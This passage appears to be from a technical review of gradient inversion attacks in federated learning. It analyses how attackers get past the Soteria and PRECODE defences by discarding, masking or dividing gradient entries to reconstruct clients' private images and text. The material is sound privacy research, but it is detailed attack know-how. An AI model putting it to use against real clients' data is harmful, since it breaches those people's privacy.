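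A made-up example, which comes from none of the papers, gives an idea of the sizes involved. The input is a single number $x$ drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker sees $y_1=x+e_1$ and $y_2=x+e_2$, where the noise terms are independent and have standard deviations 0.5 and 3. If the attacker assumes standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, its estimate is

$$\hat x=\frac{y_1/s_1^2+y_2/s_2^2}{1+1/s_1^2+1/s_2^2}.$$

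An attacker who wrongly trusts both observations at 0.5 gets $\hat x=\tfrac49(y_1+y_2)$. The error is then $-\tfrac19x+\tfrac49e_1+\tfrac49e_2$, and its mean square is

$$\frac{1}{81}+\frac{16}{81}(0.25)+\frac{16}{81}(9)\approx1.84 .$$

With no data, the attacker would guess 0 and have a mean squared error of 1, so using both observations this way is worse than using neither. Discarding the noisy observation, $y_2$, reduces the error to 0.200. With the correct weights, under which $y_2$ counts one thirty-sixth as much as $y_1$, the error is 0.196. Discarding $y_2$ therefore works nearly as well as weighting it correctly, and the attacker doesn't need to know how noisy it is.

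The attacker's mean squared error is the error of the best possible estimate from the same evidence plus the average squared distance between that estimate and the attacker's. The second term is called the excess mean square error. *Mismatched Estimation in Large Linear Systems* (2015) studies this excess for estimators that use a wrong prior, but the same split holds for a wrong likelihood. Here, discarding $y_2$ raises the error of the best estimate by 0.004 and removes an excess of 1.64.

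The trade looks different if the attacker is only slightly wrong, or if both observations are bad:

| True noise of $y_1$ and $y_2$ | Both used, trusted at 0.5 | $y_2$ discarded, $y_1$ trusted at 0.5 | $y_2$ discarded, $y_1$ weighted correctly | Both weighted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 1.84 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.196 |
| 3 and 3 | 3.57 | 5.80 | 0.900 | 0.818 |

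If the noise in $y_2$ has a true standard deviation of 0.6, an attacker who assumes 0.5 loses almost no accuracy, but would lose a lot by discarding $y_2$. Discarding becomes better than assuming 0.5 only when the true standard deviation exceeds about 0.84.

If both noise levels are 3, discarding an observation increases the error, from 0.818 to 0.900 for an attacker with the correct weights and from 3.57 to 5.80 for one who still assumes a noise level of 0.5. Neither observation is cleaner than the other, and averaging them cancels some of the noise. The overconfident attacker should rely more on its prior instead of discarding an observation.

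### What statisticians found about bad data

Statisticians face the same choice when they combine a trustworthy source of data with a doubtful one. An error in the model of either source can then distort the conclusions about both, as the review *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) explains. Keeping the doubtful source from influencing an estimate is called "cutting feedback".

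Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, simulated 100 unbiased measurements of a quantity whose true value was 0, and 1,000 more with a bias of 1. Their model allowed for bias, but its prior put the typical size at only 0.1. The estimate was about 0.06 from the 100 unbiased measurements alone and about 0.52 from all 1,100, with a reported standard deviation of only 0.07 for the latter.

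They also scored how well each approach predicted the good measurements, where scores closer to zero are better. The good data alone scored −144.5, the prior with no data −151.4, and the full model −165.0. As in the made-up example, using all the data with the wrong model gave worse predictions than using no data.

Discarding part of a wrong model isn't always the best response. Frazier and Nott (2023), in *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, proved that when the doubtful part of a model is badly wrong, estimates made without it converge to the true value as data accumulate, while estimates from the full model converge to a different value. When that part is only mildly wrong, cutting it off removes little bias and adds a lot of uncertainty. They constructed a compromise that gives the doubtful part some influence, and proved that its estimates have a lower expected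 error than those made without that part. Their theorems assume that the number of independent observations keeps growing. An attacker has one gradient whose entries depend on each other, so the results apply only by analogy.

The loss from discarding data also depends on how much good data remains. *Optimally Weighted PCA for High-Dimensional Heteroscedastic Data* (Hong, Fessler and Balzano, 2018) analyses principal component analysis, which estimates the main directions along which data points vary. The paper mixes cleaner samples with samples that have 5.75 times the noise variance, and measures recovery of the true direction on a scale where 1 is perfect. When 10% of the samples were cleaner, discarding the noisier ones gave 0.88, and keeping all the samples with the best weights gave 0.91. When 50% were cleaner, both methods gave about 0.97.

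Adding a few very noisy samples made recovery worse when all samples were weighted equally, but extra data always helped when the weights were optimal, for the same reason as in the two-line proof. Hong and colleagues also found that the usual rule, weighting each sample by the inverse of its noise variance, is not optimal for this method. It sometimes did worse than leaving the noisiest samples out, so discarding data can work better than a sensible-looking weighting that doesn't suit the estimator.

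### Noise that explains other noise

So far, the noise in the discarded part had nothing to do with the noise in the rest. A second made-up example changes that. The attacker sees

$$g_1=x+e,\qquad g_2=e,$$

where $x$ is drawn as before and $e$ is independent noise with standard deviation 3.

The second observation, $g_2$, is pure noise, so an attacker who saw only $g_2$ would learn nothing about $x$. But an attacker who has both observations can subtract the noise and recover $x$ exactly, because $g_1-g_2=x$. Discarding $g_2$ leaves only $g_1$, which is very noisy, and gives an error of 0.9.

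By the chain rule, $g_2$ adds $I(x;g_2\mid g_1)$ to the information that $g_1$ gives about $x$, and this term is infinite even though $I(x;g_2)$ is zero. Before discarding an entry, the attacker therefore has to check what it adds to the other entries, not just whether it depends on the input on its own.

Keeping $g_2$ helps even if it shows the noise imperfectly. If $g_2$ were $e$ plus a further disturbance with standard deviation 0.1, keeping it would still reduce the error from 0.9 to about 0.01. Defences that put randomness inside the model can create this situation, because one hidden random value affects many gradient entries. With dropout, for example, the zeros in some entries reveal which neurons were off when the client computed the other entries.

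### Alternatives to discarding

An attacker who doesn't want to discard noisy entries can down-weight them, marginalise over the hidden randomness, or estimate that randomness together with the input.

**Down-weighting** keeps every entry but divides its squared mismatch by its noise variance:

$$\min_{x'}\sum_j\frac{(g_j-g'_j(x'))^2}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

An entry with twice the noise variance gets half the weight, and as the variance grows without limit, the weight approaches zero, which amounts to discarding the entry. If the noise is Gaussian and independent between entries, with known variances that don't depend on the input, this weighting gives the exact likelihood. An attacker who doesn't know the variances may be able to estimate them along with the signal, as *HePPCAT* (2021) does for principal component analysis.

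Down-weighting fails in the example with shared noise. The expected value of $g_2$ is 0 for every $x$, so its term in the sum is the same for every guess. The error therefore stays at 0.9 for any weight on $g_2$.

**Marginalising**, as in the random-pruning example, averages the likelihood over the possible hidden values $r$:

$$p(g\mid x')=\int p(g\mid x',r)\,p(r)\,dr .$$

The average handles shared noise correctly. For Gaussian noise, it replaces the separate variances with a full covariance matrix, which also records how the noise in different entries is related. For a gradient with a million entries, that matrix has a trillion numbers, so the average takes far more computation than it did for random pruning.

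Averaging the candidate gradients over simulated randomness is different from averaging the likelihood, and can be useless. Suppose a client flips a fair coin and sends either $x$ or $-x$, plus a little noise. The average candidate gradient is 0 for every guess, so matching it to the observed gradient $g$ reveals nothing about $x$. The averaged likelihood has peaks at $g$ and $-g$, so the attacker learns the size of $x$ but not its sign.

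*SVDefense* (2025) analyses an attack on gradients defended with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The attacker adds the average of $n$ simulated noise draws to its candidate gradient, which raises the variance of the mismatch at the true input from $\sigma^2$ to $\frac{n+1}{n}\sigma^2$. The paper concludes that adapting to the defence weakens the attack. That is true of this adaptation, but an attacker who knows the noise is Gaussian can write down the likelihood and has no reason to simulate noise.

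Attackers can also approximate the average. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs an image by removing noise in stages. At each stage, computing the exact likelihood would require averaging over every clean image that the current one could become. The attack uses the mean of those images instead, and the bound on the resulting error grows as the images spread more widely around that mean.

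**Joint estimation** searches for the input and the hidden values at the same time:

$$\max_{x',\,r'}\;\log p(g\mid x',r')+\log p(r')+\log p(x').$$

The attacker searches for one good value of $r$, which is often much easier than averaging over all values. With shared noise, this search also recovers $x$, because only $e'=g_2$ and $x'=g_1-g_2$ match both observations.

But the extra freedom can also hurt the attack. If the attacker has only $g_1$ and leaves out the term $\log p(r')$, every guess $x'$ fits perfectly with $e'=g_1-x'$, so the data no longer constrain the input.

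Even with that term, joint estimation and marginalising can disagree. Suppose inputs A and B are equally plausible beforehand, and there are 100 equally likely hidden settings. With input A, the observed gradient has a likelihood of 1 under one setting and 0 under the rest. With input B, it has a likelihood of 0.1 under 50 settings and 0 under the rest. Joint estimation picks A because it has the highest likelihood under any single setting. Marginalising averages over all the settings, which gives 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B, so it picks B.

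### When discarding costs almost nothing

The examples suggest three conditions under which an attacker can discard part of a gradient with little loss:

1. The rest is clean, meaning that the defence has left it unchanged or nearly so.
2. The rest determines the input, meaning that no noticeably different plausible input would produce the same kept entries.
3. The discarded part does not reveal noise that also affects the rest.

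If the kept entries are perfectly clean and determine the input, shared noise can't matter. The condition about shared noise is needed when the kept entries are only nearly clean, as in PRECODE, whose sampling also mildly disturbs the earlier layers.

Encrypting part of a gradient tests whether the rest determines the input, because an attacker can learn nothing from the encrypted entries and the others remain exact. In *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025) let clients encrypt part of a gradient while the attacker matched only the rest. They increased the encrypted share until reconstructions became poor by a fixed standard. They tested only ten images and five to ten sentences per text dataset.

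Which gradient entries the client hid mattered more than how many. Against the attack of Geiping and colleagues on two small image networks, hiding the largest 20% of entries gave enough protection, but hiding the entries for the largest model *parameters* did not, at any share tested. The pattern was similar for LAMP, an attack that reconstructs text by gradient matching. On the language model GPT-2, hiding the largest 10% of entries was enough, but hiding all the attention layers, about 23% of the gradient, still let LAMP reach a word-overlap score of 0.71 out of 1.

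The importance of large entries fits an earlier result from Scheliga and colleagues. They set the smallest 90% of entries in each layer's gradient to zero on a fully connected network, and CIFAR-10 reconstructions still reached an average SSIM of 0.87.

However, an attack can fail even when the kept entries determine the input. The smaller image network has 88,648 parameters, so hiding 20% of the gradient entries leaves about 71,000 exact values for finding 3,072 pixel values. That is probably enough information, and the attack more likely failed because it is hard to find an input whose gradient matches the remaining entries.

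Gu and colleagues derive what they describe as a lower bound on reconstruction error, but the derivation assumes that the attacker's candidate gradient has random values in the hidden positions. An attacker who found the true image would automatically produce the correct values there, so the bound doesn't rule out a better attack using the same remaining gradient values.

Attacks also differ in how much of the gradient they need. DAGER recovers text analytically from the gradients of particular attention layers, so it recovers nothing when the client encrypts those layers, but LAMP can still reconstruct much of the text without them.

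## Soteria: discarding one altered layer

Soteria alters the gradient of only one layer, which makes it a nearly ideal target for an attacker who discards the altered parts. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective*, and published the final version in 2021 under the title *Soteria*. Researchers still compare new defences with it, as *Aegis* (2026) does for a defence designed for medical data.

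### How Soteria alters the gradient

A fully connected layer receives a list of features $h$, the network's internal representation of the image, and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. For a single image, the gradient of that layer is

$$\nabla_W \mathcal L = d\,h^{\mathsf T},$$

where $d$ lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Every row is a multiple of $h$, so the gradient reveals the features in the same way that the first layer's gradient reveals the input.

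Sun and colleagues ran Zhu and colleagues' attack on different parts of a gradient. Features recovered this way gave as good a reconstruction as the whole gradient, but the convolutional layer's gradient alone gave no reconstruction. They concluded that the features are the essential cause of leakage, so a client could protect itself by altering them in one layer.

The experiment doesn't establish that much. The test network had one convolutional layer with 900 weights, and the attacker was trying to recover 3,072 pixel values. The attack may have failed because it had too few numbers to work with.

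Soteria sets some of the features to zero, choosing those whose loss should most distort the attacker's reconstruction. Write $\phi$ for the part of the network before the defended layer, so that $h=\phi(x)$. The client looks for an altered list $\tilde h$ that solves

$$\max_{\tilde h}\ \big\|x-\phi^{-1}(\tilde h)\big\|_2\quad\text{with at most } \varepsilon \text{ features changed.}$$

It solves this approximately, by treating $\phi$ as linear and scoring each feature separately:

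1. The client runs the image through the network and computes the gradient as usual.
2. It gives each feature the score $|h_i|/\|\nabla_x h_i\|$, which estimates how far the image would have to move to bring that feature to zero.
3. It sets the $\varepsilon$ highest-scoring features to zero, which gives $\tilde h$.
4. It replaces the defended layer's gradient with $d\,\tilde h^{\mathsf T}$ and sends all other layers unchanged.

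For example, a feature with value 2 and sensitivity 0.5 scores 4, and a feature with value 3 and sensitivity 3 scores 1. The client zeroes the first feature.

The altered features only set some columns of one layer's gradient to zero, and they never pass through the rest of the network. At a pruning rate of 80%, a fifth of the columns keep their true values.

Soteria is slow because step 2 needs a separate derivative with respect to the image for every feature, and a layer can have thousands. *SVDefense* leaves Soteria out of an accuracy comparison because running it in every round was computationally intractable.

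In the original tests on CIFAR-10, zeroing 50% to 60% of the fully connected layer's gradient made a sample reconstruction unrecognisable. When the client instead pruned the smallest 80% of the whole gradient, the reconstruction stayed recognisable. Soteria also did not reduce accuracy at a level of protection where the other defences reduced it by as much as 6% or 9%, depending on the attack.

However, both attacks in these tests matched the whole gradient, including the zeros, which even the true image doesn't reproduce.

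### What "provable" covers

The privacy theorem assumes that $\phi$ has an inverse at both $h$ and $\tilde h$. It then gives a minimum reconstruction error,

$$\|x-x'\|_p\ \ge\ \frac{\|h-\tilde h\|_p}{\|\nabla_x\phi\|_p},\qquad x'=\phi^{-1}(\tilde h).$$

The error is at least the size of the change in the features, divided by how strongly the features respond to the image.

By definition, $x'$ is the image that an attacker gets by recovering the altered features and inverting them. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who works from other layers.

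The proof's assumptions are doubtful even for the attacker it covers. The proof replaces $\phi^{-1}$ with a linear approximation and treats the result as exact. Such approximations are reliable for small changes, but zeroing 80% of the features is a large change. The inverse also may not exist. In the network that Balunović and colleagues later attacked, $\phi$ turns 3,072 pixel values into 5,184 features, so most altered lists of features don't correspond to any image.

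Sun and colleagues also prove that federated averaging converges with Soteria, under assumptions that include strong convexity, but this proof does not guarantee privacy. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, conclude that Soteria has no provable privacy protection. They are right if "provable" means a limit on what any attacker could do, which is what differential privacy offers.

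### Dropping the layer

Balunović and colleagues' attack drops the gradient of the defended layer, $l$, from the matching loss. An attacker who doesn't know $l$ can try each layer in turn, which takes five runs on the network they tested. If a run drops the wrong layer, the zeroed columns stay in the loss and the true image can't match them, so the run with the lowest final loss probably dropped the right one. Often the attacker won't need to search, because a layer with most of its gradient columns at zero is easy to spot.

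They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, using a network with two convolutional and three linear layers and a pruning rate of 80%. They reconstructed one image at a time by cosine matching with a total-variation prior, running the optimisation from a single random start for 4,000 iterations. Sun and colleagues had stopped their own cosine attack after 120. The attacks covered the first 10 epochs of training. The reconstructions were almost perfect early on, but leakage fell as training continued. The pruning rate does not affect this attack because the attacker removes the whole layer.

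To save time, they trained the network without Soteria and applied the defence only when they attacked. The attacked model therefore had slightly different weights from one whose clients had used Soteria throughout. This difference can hardly matter after ten training steps, but it might after ten epochs.

The attack worked whether Soteria defended the first linear layer or the second. The layer sizes show how much the attacker gave up in each case:

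| Part of the network | Weights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers | 2,912 | 0.02% |
| First linear layer | 10,368,000 | 84% |
| Second linear layer | 2,000,000 | 16% |
| Third linear layer | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Balunović and colleagues warn that discarding a large layer makes reconstructions worse. In their network, two layers hold about 80% and 20% of the weights. They chose this network partly because many small convolutional networks have only one layer with a significant share. They add that a layer with a majority of the weights, like the larger one here, is uncommon in practice.

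A layer's share of the weights only roughly indicates how much information the attacker loses by dropping it. For a single image, each entry in a linear layer's weight gradient is the product of one output derivative and one input. The second linear layer's two million entries are therefore determined by 1,000 output derivatives and 2,000 inputs, or about 3,000 independent numbers.

Those 2,000 inputs are the first linear layer's outputs after the activation function, and the network computed them from the *unaltered* features. An attacker who drops the first linear layer can therefore still learn much about those features. If Soteria defends the second linear layer instead, the first layer's gradient is intact and reveals the features directly.

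If a network has only one fully connected layer, an attacker who drops that layer has only the convolutional gradients left. Sun and colleagues tested Soteria on two such networks, with about 11,700 and 2.4 million convolutional weights, and Balunović and colleagues attacked neither. The convolutional gradients are probably enough to reconstruct the image in the larger network. They may not be in the smaller one, which has fewer than four gradient entries per pixel value, each a sum over positions across the whole image.

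### The Bayesian justification

In an appendix, Balunović and colleagues derive the attack as an approximation to the Bayes-optimal one. They begin by assuming that the likelihood factorises over the layers:

$$p(g\mid x)=\prod_m p(g_m\mid x).$$

Under Soteria, the layers' gradients are independent of each other once the image is fixed, though for a trivial reason. The defence draws no random numbers, although Yue and colleagues describe it as adding randomness to one layer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* that the alteration is deterministic for a given image and model. Fixing the image therefore fixes every layer's gradient, and fixed quantities are independent of each other.

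The derivation then treats every unaltered layer as having Gaussian noise whose standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. This is correct for a single gradient, because Soteria sends the gradients of those layers unchanged. It is less accurate for federated averaging. In the published algorithm, the client updates its local model with the *altered* gradient before taking the next local step. From the second step on, the defended layer has different weights than it would without the defence, and this changes the gradients of all the other layers.

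With these two assumptions, the attacker's objective at a guess $x'$ becomes

$$\log p(g_l\mid x')+\beta\log p(x')-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{m\ne l}\|g_m-g'_m(x')\|^2 + C .$$

As $\sigma$ shrinks, the sum over clean layers outweighs everything else. A mismatch of 0.1 in one clean entry lowers the log-likelihood by 50 if $\sigma$ is 0.01, and by 5,000 if it is 0.001. Balunović and colleagues conclude that the altered layer's term, $\log p(g_l\mid x')$, becomes negligible, and they delete it. The prior would become negligible by the same reasoning, but they fix $\sigma$ at a small positive value and keep the prior.

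The layer that Soteria alters is as noiseless as the rest, because an attacker who had the right image could run Soteria on it and reproduce the altered gradient exactly. For any image that fails to reproduce it, $\log p(g_l\mid x')$ is minus infinity, so the term can't be neglected. Deleting the term would be justified if the layer were really noisy, because the term would then stay moderate while the others grew. An ideal attacker would run Soteria on every guess and match the gradients of all the layers.

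Dropping the layer works instead because the clean layers, $g_{-l}$, already determine the image, so the information the altered layer would add, $I(x;g_l\mid g_{-l})$, is close to zero. The derivation doesn't assume this condition, but the warning about large layers implies that it can fail. If two images matched the clean layers equally well, the altered layer could be used to distinguish them.

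The appendix describes the resulting Euclidean objective as exactly the one the attack uses, but the experiments used cosine matching. This difference hardly affects the argument when the defence leaves the remaining layers unaltered.

### Keeping the entries that survive

An attacker can also keep the part of the defended layer that Soteria left alone. Li and colleagues observe that the nonzero entries show which columns the client pruned. The attacker turns this pattern into a mask $M$ of zeros and ones and applies it to its own candidate gradient:

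$$\min_{x'}\ D\big(g,\ M\odot g'(x')\big)+\lambda\,\Omega(x'),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. This too is discarding, but only of the pruned entries. On the network above, it would save about two million entries of the first linear layer. The saved entries may be quite informative, because the score singles out features that are large but respond weakly to the image. The features that survive tend to respond more strongly for their size.

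The mask still leaves some evidence unused, because the client's choice of features depends on the image. The attacker would have to recompute the mask for each guess to use this evidence, but a recomputed mask changes in sudden jumps, so the optimiser has no slope to follow.

*SVDefense* measures the effect of the mask by running the attack of Geiping and colleagues with and without it. At 80% pruning on MNIST, the mask raised average reconstruction quality from 10.81 to 38.74 decibels. On CIFAR-10, the masked attack scored 24.10 decibels against Soteria and the ordinary attack scored 23.88 against no defence, so Soteria gave no protection. The network, a ResNet-18, has only one fully connected layer, so an attacker doesn't always need a second. This attacker still had the convolutional gradients and the surviving fifth of the defended layer.

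Li and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about the mask, because their attack also searches only among images that a pretrained generator can produce. On small pictures of faces defended by Soteria, it reached 10.14 decibels, compared with 4.98 for the best of four older attacks. It scored between 10.1 and 11.2 against all four defences they tried, so much of the score probably comes from what the generator learned about faces in pretraining. The reconstructions showed the right hair, head position and background, but not the exact face.

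Yue and colleagues succeeded without dropping or masking anything. Their attack searches for a small version of the image, which reduces the number of unknowns, and then enlarges and sharpens it with a neural network. At 80% pruning, with batches of 16 images and five local epochs, they obtained pictures close to the originals apart from some artefacts. They trained the sharpening network on ImageNet and also took the test images from it, so the attacker had an unusually good prior.

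Batches make the mask harder to use. Soteria's published algorithm prunes each image separately, so a column that is zero for one image can be nonzero for another. A nonzero column in the averaged gradient may therefore lack several images' contributions, and the attacker can't tell which ones. Dropping the whole layer avoids this because the other layers contain every image's full contribution.

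## PRECODE: discarding the layers made random

PRECODE makes the network itself random, whereas Soteria alters only one layer's gradient. This randomness affects the gradient of every layer, but some much more than others, so an attacker first has to decide which layers are affected enough to discard.

### How the bottleneck works

Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2021), in *PRECODE*, proposed inserting a small module into an existing network, normally just before the output layer. The module is a variational bottleneck, a component borrowed from generative modelling. It replaces the features $z$ that reach it with a random substitute:

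1. The encoder, a fully connected layer, turns $z$ into $K$ means $\mu$ and $K$ standard deviations $\sigma$.
2. The client draws $K$ random numbers $\varepsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and computes $b=\mu+\sigma\odot\varepsilon$.
3. The decoder, another fully connected layer, turns $b$ into new features $\hat z$, as many as there were in $z$.
4. The rest of the network makes its prediction from $\hat z$.

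Left to itself, the network could learn to shrink $\sigma$ to zero and so switch the noise off. The training loss therefore includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for distributions that differ from a standard Gaussian:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{prediction}}+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big).$$

In the original tests, with $K=256$ and $\beta=0.001$, PRECODE appeared to give complete protection. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of Geiping and colleagues' attack fell from 100% to 0% on two fully connected networks, and from 42.45% to 0% on LeNet, a small convolutional network. A reconstruction counted as a success if its SSIM was at least 0.6, rather than the later threshold of 0.5. Test accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points.

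### Why the ordinary attack does not converge

The attacker's copy of the network also contains the module, and it draws fresh random numbers each time it computes a candidate gradient. If the client drew $\varepsilon$ and the attacker's copy draws $\varepsilon'$, the two bottleneck vectors differ by $\sigma\odot(\varepsilon-\varepsilon')$ even for the correct image. In the extreme case where the penalty pushes every mean to 0 and every standard deviation to 1, the two vectors are independent, and with $K=256$ their cosine similarity would typically be within about 0.06 of zero.

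The client's own image therefore has a large matching loss that changes at every step, so the optimiser's search direction keeps changing and it does not converge. When Scheliga and colleagues tracked candidate gradients during an attack, the entries for layers after the sampling step fluctuated widely, while those for earlier layers were more stable. The first layer's candidate gradient nevertheless had near-zero similarity to the client's throughout, because the later layers dominated the matching loss.

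Scheliga and colleagues attribute the large gradients of the later layers to the added penalty. That can't be the direct cause, because the penalty depends only on $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and adds nothing to the gradient of the decoder or the output layer. The gradients may instead be large because the sampled features are larger than ordinary ones.

PRECODE's reputation still rests partly on attacks of this kind. For *FEDLAD*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield (2024) ran GradInversion on batches of eight CIFAR-10 images. The average SSIM was 0.645 without a defence and 0.025 with PRECODE. The survey *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025) repeats the original 0% success rate, although two kinds of attack had got past the module by then.

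### Dividing out the noise

The original paper tested PRECODE only against attacks that search for an image. It said that analytical attacks might work, but would probably need "sophisticated ways to account for the stochastic sampling". For a fully connected network, however, an attacker can recover the input simply by dividing one gradient by another.

For neuron $i$ in the first layer, the weight gradient is the bias gradient, $\delta_i$, times the input $x$. The client's random numbers affect $\delta_i$, because the loss depends on them, but the input $x$ entered the network before any sampling took place. Dividing gives

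$$\frac{\delta_i(\varepsilon)\,x}{\delta_i(\varepsilon)}=x .$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5. If one draw gives $\delta_i=0.2$, the two gradient entries are 0.1 and 0.2. If another draw gives $\delta_i=-0.05$, they are $-0.025$ and $-0.05$. In both cases, the first entry divided by the second is 0.5, the pixel's value.

Balunović and colleagues tested this attack on CIFAR-10 with a network of five layers of 500 neurons. They wrote their own version of PRECODE, because no public code existed then, and placed it before the last layer. Every reconstruction had a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 150 decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, that is a mean squared error below $10^{-15}$, about the size of the computer's rounding error.

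For a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker needs only 3,073 numbers from a single neuron and can discard the rest of the gradient, because those numbers already determine the input. In Bayesian terms, as Balunović and colleagues explain, the posterior puts all its weight on one image. The prior then makes no difference, and the attacker does not need to average over the hidden randomness.

Geiping and colleagues prove that the same division works for any fully connected layer with a bias, wherever it sits in the network. PRECODE's encoder is such a layer, so even in a convolutional network an attacker can divide the encoder's weight gradient by its bias gradient and obtain the features $z$ exactly. Adding the module may therefore give the attacker a new place to read off features.

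Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi showed how to separate the mixture of images that division returns for a batch, when the first layer is fully connected and uses ReLU activations (*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, 2026). Some neurons respond to only one image in the batch, and division at such a neuron gives that image exactly. The attacker then subtracts that image's contribution from the other neurons, which leaves more neurons with a single image, and repeats the process. An honest-but-curious server recovered 94% to 100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images this way. PRECODE would probably hamper the subtraction, because an image's contribution depends on the client's hidden draw, but it would not affect the first round of divisions.

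### Does removing the biases help?

Scheliga and colleagues responded to this attack by proposing to delete the bias terms. On CIFAR-10, deleting them changed the accuracy of a fully connected network from 59.80% to 59.67% with PRECODE, and from 59.91% to 59.98% without it.

Removing the biases prevents this division, but an attacker can find the divisor in other ways. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) gives a more general formula, which replaces the bias gradient with the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output, multiplied by the slope of the activation function. An attacker can calculate both by working backwards from the end of the network. *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) does this for fully connected networks without biases. Its attack recovers the label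 and the last layer's input, then uses each layer's results to solve the layer before it.

The same procedure should work through PRECODE. Since $b_i=\mu_i+\sigma_i\varepsilon_i$, the derivative of the prediction loss with respect to $\mu_i$ equals its derivative with respect to $b_i$, whatever the noise $\varepsilon_i$. An attacker who has worked back to the decoder therefore also has the divisor for the encoder, apart from a small correction for the penalty, without needing to know the noise.

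A missing bias gradient also makes little difference to some learned attacks. *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (2025) describes a generative attack that normally uses the last layer's bias gradient. When that gradient was missing, the attack used a small neural network to estimate it from the weight gradient. Reconstruction quality fell from 20.38 to 19.35 decibels for LeNet on CIFAR-10, and from 14.42 to 14.30 for a ResNet on ImageNet. These networks had no PRECODE module, and the test removed only one layer's bias gradient.

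### Matching only the layers before the decoder

The "Ignore" attack of Scheliga and colleagues does not need biases. The attacker leaves the gradients of the decoder and every later layer out of the matching loss, and minimises

$$D\big([G^{(1)},\dots,G^{(E)}],\,[G'^{(1)},\dots,G'^{(E)}]\big),$$

where $G^{(E)}$ is the encoder's gradient and a prime marks the attacker's candidate. The attacker's copy of the module keeps sampling, so even the entries that remain in the loss vary from step to step.

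The first version of the attack, published in 2022, targeted a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Reconstructions had an average SSIM of 0.01 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the matching loss included the whole gradient, and 1.00 on both when it left out the gradients of PRECODE and all later layers.

The structure of the gradient explains why the cut belongs where it does. As in the layer that Soteria defends, each weight gradient for a single image is a column of derivatives (the multipliers below) times the layer's input:

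| Layer | Weight gradient | Multipliers | Layer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | $\delta\,x^{\mathsf T}$ | Random | Exact |
| Encoder | $d\,z^{\mathsf T}$ | Random | Exact |
| Decoder | $r\,b^{\mathsf T}$ | Random | Random |
| Output layer | $q\,\hat z^{\mathsf T}$ | Random | Random |

In the layers up to the encoder, the noise changes only the multipliers. From the decoder onwards, it also changes each layer's input, so the attacker compares its own random vector with the client's.

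For the first layer, the cosine similarity between client and candidate gradients splits into two factors:

$$\cos(\delta x^{\mathsf T},\,\delta' x'^{\mathsf T})=\cos(\delta,\delta')\,\cos(x,x').$$

If the client's multipliers and the attacker's have a similarity of 0.8, the similarity of the gradients can't exceed 0.8, even for the correct image. This is why similarity levelled off in Scheliga and colleagues' experiments, near 0.8 on the fully connected network and between 0.7 and 0.8 on a convolutional one, compared with almost 1 on undefended networks. They attributed the plateau to backpropagation, which carries the sampling noise into the earlier layers.

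A similarity of 0.8 doesn't prevent a perfect reconstruction. As long as the multipliers agree reasonably well, a better guess at $x$ still raises the second factor, so the optimiser can reach the right image even if the gradients still differ noticeably.

### What the attack costs

On the fully connected network with PRECODE, the Ignore attack took an average of 9,366 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 7,897 on MNIST. Attacks on the undefended network took 2,869 and 1,666, so PRECODE multiplied the number of iterations by 3.26 and 4.74. Scheliga and colleagues conclude that the module makes attacks notably harder to compute.

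These factors probably overstate the difficulty. An attack stopped when its loss fell below $10^{-5}$, when the loss hadn't improved for 4,000 iterations, or after 20,000 iterations. A similarity of 0.8 means a cosine distance of 0.2, so attacks on PRECODE could never stop by the first rule. Most must have stopped by the second, and subtracting those final 4,000 iterations leaves factors of about 1.9 for CIFAR-10 and 2.3 for MNIST.

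The accuracies reported for these networks match those of the versions *with* biases. If the attacked networks did have biases, the exact division would have recovered each image without any search.

### Convolutional networks

In 2023, Scheliga and colleagues tested which layers an attacker has to omit. They attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images on a network of three convolutional layers and one output layer, with PRECODE just before the output layer.

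| Network | Gradients left out | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | None | 96.88% |
| PRECODE | None | 0% |
| PRECODE | Decoder only | 0% |
| PRECODE | Output layer only | 0% |
| PRECODE | Decoder and output layer | 85.94% |

Omitting only one of the random layers does not help the attack, because the other still keeps the optimiser from converging. An attacker who tried dropping one layer at a time, as Balunović and colleagues suggest for Soteria, would wrongly conclude that discarding layers does not work against PRECODE.

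Other convolutional networks held up much better. The 2022 paper gives these average reconstruction qualities, in decibels, for the attack that leaves out PRECODE's gradients and all later ones:

| Network | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, PRECODE | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, PRECODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 60.09 | 48.02 | 59.50 | 49.52 |
| LeNet | 34.47 | 8.64 | 15.61 | 9.63 |
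| ResNet-18 | 18.24 | 7.40 | 16.27 | 10.19 |
| Vision transformer | 33.35 | 14.00 | 30.96 | 10.78 |

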